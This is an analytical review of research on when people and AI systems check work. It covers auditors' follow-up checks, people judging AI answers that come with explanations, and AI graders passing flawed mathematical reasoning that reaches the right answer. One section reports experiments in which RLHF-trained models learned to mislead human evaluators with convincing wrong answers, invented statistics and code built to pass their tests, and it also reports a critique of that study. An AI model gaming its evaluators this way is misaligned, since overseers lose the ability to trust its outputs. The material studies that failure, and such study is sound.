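Journal of Accountancy's *Analytical Procedures and Audit Planning Decisions* (2001) summarises an experiment by Steven Glover, James Jiambalvo and Jane Kennedy in which 67 auditors decided how much more checking to plan for an imaginary client whose figures had changed significantly and unexpectedly. Management explained the change, and the auditors saw either extensive or minimal evidence for that explanation. Management also either had or lacked an obvious incentive to misstate the results.

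When corroboration was minimal, 25% of the auditors revised their plans if there was no obvious incentive, and 56% planned more tests if there was one. The auditors responded to the motive, as they should, but 44% of those who had both a poorly supported explanation and a reason to distrust its source added no tests, although they should have under auditing standards. These percentages can't show how much the explanation itself was responsible, because no group saw the odd figure without one, and some auditors might have left their plans alone anyway.

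Ditto and Lopez, Emerson and colleagues, and Glover's team in 2004 all changed the result and kept everything else as similar as they could. Koonce changed what auditors did with an explanation, and the planning experiment changed how well supported the explanation was. Both kept the odd figure the same. Mahoney changed both results and interpretations, but in different groups of reviewers, and the interpretations came only with ambiguous data. None of these experiments combined good and bad results with plausible and implausible explanations, so none can show whether a plausible explanation makes people check a success less.

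Such an experiment would need at least four groups, one for each combination of a good or bad result with or without a plausible explanation. Every group would receive the same planted error in the working. The experimenter would record whether people reported the error and how long they spent on the working. If a success and an explanation each reduce checking by a fixed amount, the reduction in the group with both should equal the sum of those amounts. If the explanation matters mainly because it makes people feel they can stop checking after a success, the reduction in that group should be larger than the sum.

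### When checking finds nothing

The experiments above concern what people want to be true, but employees also have to consider what their supervisors will think of the time they spend checking. In 2016, Joseph Brazel and three colleagues examined how supervisors evaluate auditors who follow up a warning sign. They again found outcome bias, this time in how supervisors judged the decision to check. Supervisors gave better evaluations when the extra work uncovered a misstatement than when it uncovered nothing, even though they acknowledged that the work was appropriate.

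Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the study in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*. They found the same pattern and tried to reduce it, but failed. The gap also persisted when the auditor had obtained the supervisor's approval before doing the extra work, and when the auditor had recorded the reason for that work in the budget file.

A junior auditor who is marked down for checks that find nothing might learn to check less. Most warning signs are innocent. Suppose that one in ten leads to a real misstatement, and that an auditor loses one evaluation point for each check that finds nothing. Checking then benefits the auditor only if finding a misstatement earns more than nine points, however valuable the checks are to the firm and to investors. The real odds may be worse than one in ten. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites an examination of 160 samples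 from 51 audits in which nearly 60% contained no misstatement, and 26% of the auditors in its own experiment had never detected a material one.

But a fruitless check may not lower an auditor's evaluation. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues think earlier researchers misread the gap between the evaluations of auditors who found something and those who found nothing. The gap could reflect a bonus for the first group rather than a penalty for the second. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the decision to investigate from its outcome and from the time it took. They found a bonus but no penalty, and supervisors didn't mark auditors down for going over budget when they found nothing. If they are right, the example above is too gloomy, because checking can raise an auditor's evaluation without the risk of lowering it.

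The disagreement matters less in firms that rank their auditors against each other, which is common practice. There, an auditor with an average evaluation falls behind a colleague with a bonus, whatever the difference is called. But an auditor who skipped the check gets no bonus either. Whether an auditor benefits from checking depends on how a check that finds nothing compares with not checking. Marshall and colleagues made this comparison, which is left out when checks that find something are compared only with checks that find nothing.

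An obvious remedy is to reward auditors for appropriate checks that find nothing. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer tested this with 112 auditors. Each was told to imagine having recently done such a check for a new supervisor, who gave half of them a good evaluation for it and half a middling one. The auditors then examined a client whose sales were growing while other measures, such as its number of customers, were falling. The researchers made the fall mild, moderate or severe and asked whether the sales figure needed further investigation.

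The reward backfired. Auditors who received it saw it as unexpected luck, and those who saw it that way were less inclined to investigate. Rewarded auditors didn't become more willing to investigate as the warning signs grew more severe, although they recognised that the signs contradicted the client's figures. They were also less willing to tell their manager about the severe signs. The researchers attribute this to a wish to quit while ahead. That explanation is less certain than the findings about what auditors did, because it rests partly on a correlation between how they viewed the reward and how they then acted.

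Rewards for checking may still work. These auditors had received only one good evaluation, from a supervisor they barely knew, and they didn't expect another. In the published version of the study, Brazel and colleagues report that auditors became more sceptical when a supervisor consistently rewarded fruitless checks.

*A Matter of Perspective* describes an experiment in which supervisors who first imagined themselves in the auditor's position gave higher evaluations for appropriate checks that found nothing. What supervisors expect from their own bosses may matter as much. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also surveyed 127 supervisors, and those who expected their superiors to reward them for a subordinate's fruitless check gave that subordinate a better evaluation.

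## People checking AI answers that come with explanations

The reviewers and auditors in the last section could see how a study or a calculation had come out, but people who ask an AI system a question usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Experiments on AI answers therefore show what an explanation does when there is no known success to influence people. Most of these experiments measure whether people accept the answer, not whether they check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using AI systems that can be wrong. By its classification, all 18 examined whether people relied on the answers, but only six examined whether people verified them.

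### The same answer with and without an explanation

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both, and some with neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers.

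| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Would ask a follow-up, Theta right | Would ask a follow-up, Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

The questions came from books of odd facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. The wrong answer usually sounded more natural, which is presumably why people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers were presented alone. Averaged over answers with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about nine percentage points and with wrong ones by about seven. People evidently took the explanations as a reason to believe the answers,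 but the explanations did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations also more than halved the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Liquin and Lombrozo's finding that people were more curious about follow-up questions when an answer had satisfied them, because they compared more and less satisfying explanations, while Kim and colleagues compared an explanation with none. Someone told only "lungs" may want to ask why, and an explanation answers that question. The drop therefore doesn't show that people became less willing to test the answer.

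The evidence on checking itself is weaker. Explanations gave people up to 180 more words to read but did not reliably change how long they took. People clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. They clicked a little less often when the answer also had an explanation (24% compared with 28%), though that difference could be due to chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. However, people who click on sources may also be more careful in other ways.

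People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources alone, and the most right answers when they saw sources with an explanation. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources lowers people's accuracy if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time and raises it if the AI is right more often. This assumes that people would respond to each kind of answer in the same way if the AI were more reliable. An explanation can therefore make people more accurate on average even if it also leads them to accept more wrong answers.

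Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could have refuted those answers from the explanations alone. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

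*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured more directly whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgment 100%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 59% and 60%. The models' own probabilities for their answers scored between 75% and 78%, so the explanations did not convey much of the information the models had about which answers were right.

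In a second experiment, with 179 of these people, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference. The researchers had varied the expressions of confidence regardless of how sure the model was, which probably made the answers harder to judge at every length.

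People were better at judging whether the answers were correct when the wording matched the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed this by reanalysing only the cases where the wording and confidence already matched. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer when they doubted the AI's. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

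### Explanations with and without access to the evidence

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check information an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong on average. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search method ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the third saw an explanation of the answer written by a different model, without the article.

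| | Full article | Relevant passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (implied) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted (implied) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. They show why the groups' overall accuracy did not differ reliably. People with explanations missed most of the errors but almost never rejected a right answer. Judged by total accuracy alone, the explanations seem to have done little harm, but the task was to find errors.

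The group with explanations had a good reason to accept more answers. Their instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the researchers had told that model to justify whatever answer it received. Participants had no way to find this out, so those who believed the instructions thought a second system had already checked each answer. The group's speed is also weak evidence that they chose to check less, since they had no article to search. Contrary to its instructions, the model explained why some of the wrong answers were wrong, so its explanations may have exposed some of the errors that people caught.

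An exploratory analysis found no difference in accuracy between the groups on short answers, such as a study's location. On lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the article. The explanations also increased people's trust in the system that extracted the answers, which was 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the article. But they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted their articles or passages.

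*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did have access to the evidence. Each of 208 participants considered eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Two documents of evidence were a click away on the same screen. A control group saw only the verdict and the percentage, while the other groups also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the system's certainty.

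| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Participants who saw explanations checked considerably less, but they did not accept reliably more wrong verdicts. This is good evidence that people can check less without accepting more errors. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people can easily reach the evidence. Some participants reported that the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Opening fewer documents may also have been sensible, because the explanations quoted or summarised them.

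The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations do no harm. Explaining the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by an estimated four percentage points, about the same as the rise Kim and colleagues found for answers without sources. With about 70 people in each group and four wrong verdicts per person, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Participants may also have been more cautious because they could choose "do more research", which carried no penalty and sounded responsible.

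### When a supporting explanation makes a right answer less convincing

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) found that an argument for a right answer can make it seem less plausible. The researchers took 100 common-sense questions from two AI benchmarks and used one right and one wrong answer to each. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. The AI model GPT-4o wrote one rationale for each answer and one against it. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both rationales. Five people rated each answer under each condition, making 3,000 ratings, and the researchers compared these with 1,000 earlier ratings from people who had seen no rationale.

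A rationale supporting an answer raised the average rating of wrong answers from 2.34 to 2.81 on one benchmark and from 2.41 to 2.86 on the other. It lowered the average rating of right answers from 4.10 to 3.84 and from 4.35 to 3.91, respectively. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank by over 40% on both benchmarks. A rationale against an answer lowered the ratings of both right and wrong answers, with right answers falling by more than a point.

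Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than is needed. When someone argues at length that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, readers may wonder why it needs arguing and conclude that the answer is only plausible. The AI models the researchers tested instead rated right answers higher, on average, after reading a supporting rationale.

A simpler possibility is that an extra paragraph made people less decisive, which would also raise low ratings and lower high ones. This can't fully explain the results, because rationales against wrong answers lowered ratings that were already low. The people who saw no rationale had taken part in an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may also have contributed.

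These results contradict the general claim that explanations make answers more credible. But people with supporting rationales distinguished less clearly between right and wrong answers than people with none, so the results do not suggest that explanations help people catch errors. The questions were also ones on which people needed little help. Someone who already knows that bedrooms are private can only lose confidence by reading an argument for it, whereas people who answered Theta's questions about odd facts had more to gain from an explanation.

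There is some evidence that explanations can help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's sense of what they did and didn't know, and so their decisions about what to delegate to the AI. Koch attributes the benefit to explanations that let people see where the model's reasoning differed from their own. A fluent defence of the answer may not give readers anything to compare with their own thinking.

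### Why people accept wrong answers with explanations

Perhaps people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, a fluent explanation should increase people's acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, and a longer one should do so even if the extra words don't help them judge the answer. Steyvers and colleagues' results on length fit this well. So do some remarks from a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers, while four others, who all knew a good deal about such systems, rejected that idea. Someone who believes the explanations are faithful will naturally see a sensible one as evidence of a sensible process.

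Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and accept wrong answers when checking doesn't seem worth it. An explanation should then reduce this overreliance if it makes checking easy enough. They tested this by having people solve mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. How often people accepted wrong suggestions depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. In some versions of the task, explanations reduced overreliance.

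Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help people decide well only when they make the AI's answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI system says that 8,051 is not a prime number. Checking that from scratch is tedious, but if the system adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a reader can confirm it with one multiplication. Most explanations of factual answers don't make checking easier in this way. A paragraph about the populations of Brazil and South America, for example, supports an answer with further claims that a careful reader must also look up. Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar contrast between sources and explanations. Sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

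Signs of competence alone can't easily explain the effect of money in the mazes, because a larger reward does not make the AI look any less competent. The results with self-contradicting explanations are also a problem for that account and fit Fok and Weld's view better, since people accepted fewer wrong answers when the text gave them a way to see the error. But people still accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction that anyone could find, so making an error easy to verify is not enough if people don't look. Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75 however many errors they caught, so on the cost-benefit account, even a few seconds of arithmetic may not have been worth the trouble.

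An experiment without explanations poses a problem for the cost-benefit account in turn. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received three responses, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions, such as having the lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the responses and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. Yet everyone could check the requirements in the same way, by comparing the responses with the instructions.

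They also missed more errors in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered, although the questions had been about preferences, not the requirements. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, which suggests that they thought it had dealt with those particular matters, not that it was more competent overall. However, the responses did follow the preferences they had given, so they may have accepted some faulty responses because they liked them better.

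The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they fit together in the checking rule from the first section. Signs of competence affect how likely a person thinks a flaw is. A verifiable explanation makes a flaw easier to find, and a reward for accuracy means the person loses more by missing one. People can therefore miss errors when fluent explanations make flaws seem rarer than they are.

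This also suggests why general warnings have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues report that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another study they review, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors. People already know that mistakes are possible, but a specific description raises their estimate of the chance of a flaw where flaws are likely, so they know which answers to check.

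### Training AI systems on human approval

If people approve of convincing wrong answers, a system trained to win their approval may learn to produce more of them. AI companies commonly train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people will rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the results in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

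The researchers trained small models, now long out of date, on two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators with experience as teachers, writers, editors or students had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten university students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Participants judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

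For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, which score answers during training. One learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in the same kind of task, and the other from people's general preferences between chatb
replies. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on a few simple tests.

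| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

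The models' answers barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved of them more often. In the first reading condition, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for true correctness, the models improved at the task and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward had caused the misleading answers.

Evaluators did not seem to be trying less. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. In the reading task, people used the full three minutes both before and after training, so their times could not show a difference in effort. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and would take most people roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators had to choose which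 parts to check. After training, they also had to contend with invented statistics and more consistent arguments.

Something similar happened with the programs. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests, and its faulty programs tended to pass them. In one case, a faulty program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but programs like it were easier to reject because they often failed the first test an evaluator tried. These evaluators did check, but the training had favoured programs that pass the kind of checks they ran.

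Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports serious faults in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passages. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with general preferences, the trained model gave the same option, either the first or the second, about 98% of the time.

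They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, and the choice of model or method explains some of the rest. Wen's team told them that the restrictions were deliberate and realistic, since people in a hurry don't see everything either. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model sees, but a weaker reason to ask a model questions about a story it has mostly not seen.

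Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three conditions. Their corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, but they did not repeat any of the human evaluations, so the rerun could not show whether training had made those answers more convincing. In the programming task, they found that the training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not repeat the training without these limits. Wen and colleagues' results are still good evidence that people can work as hard as before and accept more wrong answers, because that depends on the outputs the evaluators saw, not on how the models came to produce them, though the results don't reliably show how often standard training produces such outputs.

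## Grading flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer

A grader who can solve the problem knows whether the answer is right, unlike most people who ask an AI system a question. Such a grader might see that the answer matches and pass the solution without following its steps. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* by giving people and AI models solutions to mathematics problems that had the right answer but deliberately flawed reasoning.

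### Four kinds of flaw

The researchers started from published problems with correct worked solutions, some at primary-school level and some much harder. They made 1,001 flawed versions, roughly 250 for each of four kinds of flaw, and checked them all by hand.

For *missing premises*, they deleted a fact from the question and left the solution unchanged. One edited question asks only how many students are catching up on homework, so a solution that begins with a class of 24 uses a number that isn't in the question. For *shuffled reasoning*, they put the steps in random order. For *missing reasoning*, they removed an essential step. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting 15. For *circular reasoning*, the AI model Gemini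 3 Flash wrote pompous solutions that assert the answer instead of deriving it.

A grader who only compares answers will pass most of these. Missing premises are the exception, because anyone who tries to solve the shortened question will find it has no answer.

Graders received a problem and a solution and gave a mark from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. The researchers counted a mark as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or less than 3 for a flawed one. For comparison, they also included the original sound solutions and a set that Gemini 3 Flash had written with faulty steps and wrong answers.

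### People and models as graders

The human study used only primary-school problems. Each of the 195 US adults solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each type. They earned $10 plus ten cents for every correct response. Nine AI models did the same tasks on the full set of problems, including the harder ones.

| | Problems solved | Sound solutions marked correctly | Wrong solutions marked correctly | Flawed solutions with right answers marked correctly |
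|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| AI models | 94.7% or more | 90.5% or more | 97.4% or more | 25.2% to 83.4% |

In the last column, OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, GPT 5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 83.4%. So a model that could solve nearly every problem might still give full marks to half the flawed solutions. The models wrote more reasoning when grading these solutions than when solving problems themselves, so they did not miss the flaws for lack of effort. People took less time to grade than to solve, but they spent longer on flawed solutions with right answers than on sound ones. This suggests that at least some of them kept checking after they saw the right answer, although a wordy circular solution also takes longer to read.

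People did only 5.8 points worse on flawed solutions with right answers than on wrong solutions. With 585 marks of each type, the true gap could plausibly be between about one and eleven points. Skipped steps may account for the whole gap, since people caught only about half of them. If the four kinds of flaw were equally common in the human study, people must have caught about 83% of the other three kinds, slightly more than they caught in wrong solutions.

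People marked down 17% of sound solutions, so if they marked down half of those with a skipped step, they were noticing some difference between the two. Sun and colleagues describe the result for skipped steps as close to chance, but it should be compared with the 17% rate, not with a coin toss.

The table does not isolate the effect of a right answer on a grader, because the wrong solutions also contained different mistakes. The researchers did check whether the wrong solutions might have had a recognisable style. They had Gemini 3 Flash write 240 more in the style of the originals, and five models still marked down between 89% and nearly 100% of them, so style explains little. But one of the new solutions subtracts 3,000 from 18,000 and gets 12,000. A grader can spot that error in a single line, whereas to notice a skipped step it has to realise that something is missing.

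The table also overstates how well people did relative to the models, because only the models were given the harder problems, and they did worse on those.

The human study provides little evidence about whether people check when nobody asks them to. Its graders had instructions to be rigorous and earned money for being right, and two-thirds of the solutions they graded were flawed. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, only about 1% of those with right answers had a flaw that undermined the conclusion. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly reports that AI solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems hardly ever combined a right answer with invalid reasoning. However, an AI model checked those solutions and may have missed the kinds of flaws that models tend to miss. The same paper found that the combination was common when models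 had to pick the better of two responses and justify the choice. This is unsurprising because a bad argument has an even chance of picking the right one.

The human graders also had to work out for themselves whether an answer was right. They could solve only about four in five such problems, so some of them presumably graded right answers without knowing they were right.

### Crediting steps that the solution lacks

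Sun and colleagues call the models' failure an *answer confirmation bias*. They say a model works out the right answer, sees it in the solution, and then overlooks or excuses the steps that led to it. Their main example is a circular solution to a problem about matchbox vehicles. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles in all and twice as many cars as trucks, so he has 20 trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the number of trucks must be 20. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, and so t = 20, although the solution contains no equation or calculation.

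This example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the solution also says that 20 is the only integer which, when doubled to represent the cars, "completes the set of 60". A generous reader could take that to mean that 20 and 40 add up to 60, which shows that the answer works but not how to find it. The model supplied the derivation itself and credited it to the student.

DeepSeek R1 did something similar with Henry's bicycle trip. Its response pointed out that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, but it inferred that the student must have subtracted them "internally" and gave full marks. In a shuffled solution about a man watching a 52-hour show, the first line adds 22 and 11, and only later lines explain where those numbers come from. GPT-5.4 recalculated everything, got matching values, and described the order as "not ideal" but not a flaw. The instructions had included an example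 of a shuffled solution that should get a mark of 1.

The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the graders' written reasoning to see how common such behaviour was. It recorded whether a grader had solved the problem first or followed the student's steps, and whether the grader had missed the flaw, excused it or penalised it. Graders often solved the problem first. They often missed or excused flaws when the answer was right, but rarely when it was wrong. However, the classifier agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time, and the solutions with wrong answers again contained other kinds of error. The graders in the matchbox and bicycle examples were classified as having followed the steps, so a model can miss a flaw without first solving the problem.

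### Changing only the answer

Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer causes the failure, using four open models whose internal workings they could alter. They took flawed solutions that a model had wrongly judged correct and made copies with the final answer raised by one. As a model processes a solution, it converts each piece of text into patterns of numbers, which it passes through a series of layers. The researchers recorded the patterns that the wrong answer produced, then ran the model on the original solution and replaced the patterns for the right answer with the recorded ones. The text of the reasoning stayed the same. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

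| Model | Changed the written answer | Changed the internal signal in all layers | Changed it in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the answer affects the verdict, because nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence that a right answer hides flaws, because a solution with a wrong answer deserves to fail whatever its steps are like. In one of the paper's examples, that is why it failed. GPT-oss-20B passed a circular solution that simplified an algebraic expression to one beginning 21a⁵. After the swap, the model failed the solution for having 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵, but still didn't mention the missing algebra.

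The change rates were similar for all four kinds of flaw, ranging from 40% to 67%. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the failure requires the right answer, whatever the flaw. But we would also expect similar rates if the models were simply rejecting wrong numbers. A stricter test would count only the rejections that identify the original flaw. It would also help to make the same swap in sound solutions and count how many the models then reject.

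One response shows a model justifying its verdict by the answer. The solution to a problem about a fundraiser states the correct answer, nine hours, without calculating it. GPT-oss-20B noticed that the calculation was missing but passed the solution because the answer was correct, although it had been told to fail any solution with logical gaps even if the answer matched. When the researchers changed the answer to ten, the model again called the answer correct and passed the solution. In this case, at least, the model relied on a belief that the answer was right without properly checking it.

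The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was reading sound or flawed reasoning. For GPT-oss-20B, the classifier was about 89% accurate on new solutions that the model had graded correctly, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had passed. They conclude that a right answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the classifier learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the quality of the reasoning, because the verdict was correct in every training example. It would then be wrong whenever the model's verdict was wrong.

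A classifier trained on every type of case did little better on the fooled cases overall, but shuffled solutions were a large exception. GPT-oss-20B marked down only 23% of them, while such a classifier identified 84%. Evidence that the steps were out of order was therefore present inside the model. Like GPT-5.4 with the 52-hour show, it may have detected the problem without treating it as a reason to fail the solutions.

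### Models that score each step

Some AI developers train *process reward models* to score reasoning one step at a time. Developers can use these scores to reward good steps when training other models. One might expect process reward models to do better here, since they are trained to judge individual steps.

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues tested three models that score each step of a solution, along with one called Jev that rates a solution as a whole. Counting a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 94% of solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of flawed solutions with right answers. It rejected 91% of circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step. The lowest rejection rate for any model on solutions with a missing step was 18%.

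These results count against answer confirmation as the whole explanation. The Qwen model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it has usually scored the early steps before it reaches the final answer. In the wrong solutions, the average of its lowest score so far had dropped below 0.5 before the halfway mark. It was responding to errors in the steps, which suggests that the errors in wrong solutions were easier to spot for reasons unrelated to the answer. The larger models may have found those errors easier to spot for the same reasons.

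A right answer could still have influenced these models during training. Paying people to label steps is expensive, so developers often have a model continue a solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose the solution about Henry jumps from 40 miles to 25, the right answer. A capable model continuing from there will nearly always finish with 25, so the faulty step gets a nearly perfect label. The label measures how often a model succeeds after the step, not whether the step follows from the ones before it. Sun and colleagues suggest this as a cause, and suggest more broadly that rewarding models for right answers makes them poor judges of reasoning, but they tested neither idea.

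### Whether a skipped step is an error

How much working a student must show depends on the teacher and the purpose of the exercise. Sun and colleagues' grading instructions listed "logical leaps" among the significant errors, but none of the six marked examples lost marks for a skipped step. The example with a missing premise leaves out the final subtraction, but the only errors identified in its explanation are the made-up premises. Someone who passes the solution about Henry may have noticed the jump from 40 to 25 and thought any reader could fill it in.

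Experts also disagree about how to grade such reasoning. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached acceptable conclusions without citing Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. One examiner objected that the reasoning left out the decisive provision. The other thought the provision was implicit and the reasoning supported the conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both pointed out the omission but still rated the reasoning acceptable.

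A formal proof has to cite the rule behind each step. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes an AI proof that concludes that something is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers. At that step, the proof doesn't cite the rule needed to connect those facts to the conclusion. A program that checks logical steps rejected it, but AI judges accepted it. The judges were wrong by the standard of a formal proof, though someone marking an essay might also have accepted it.

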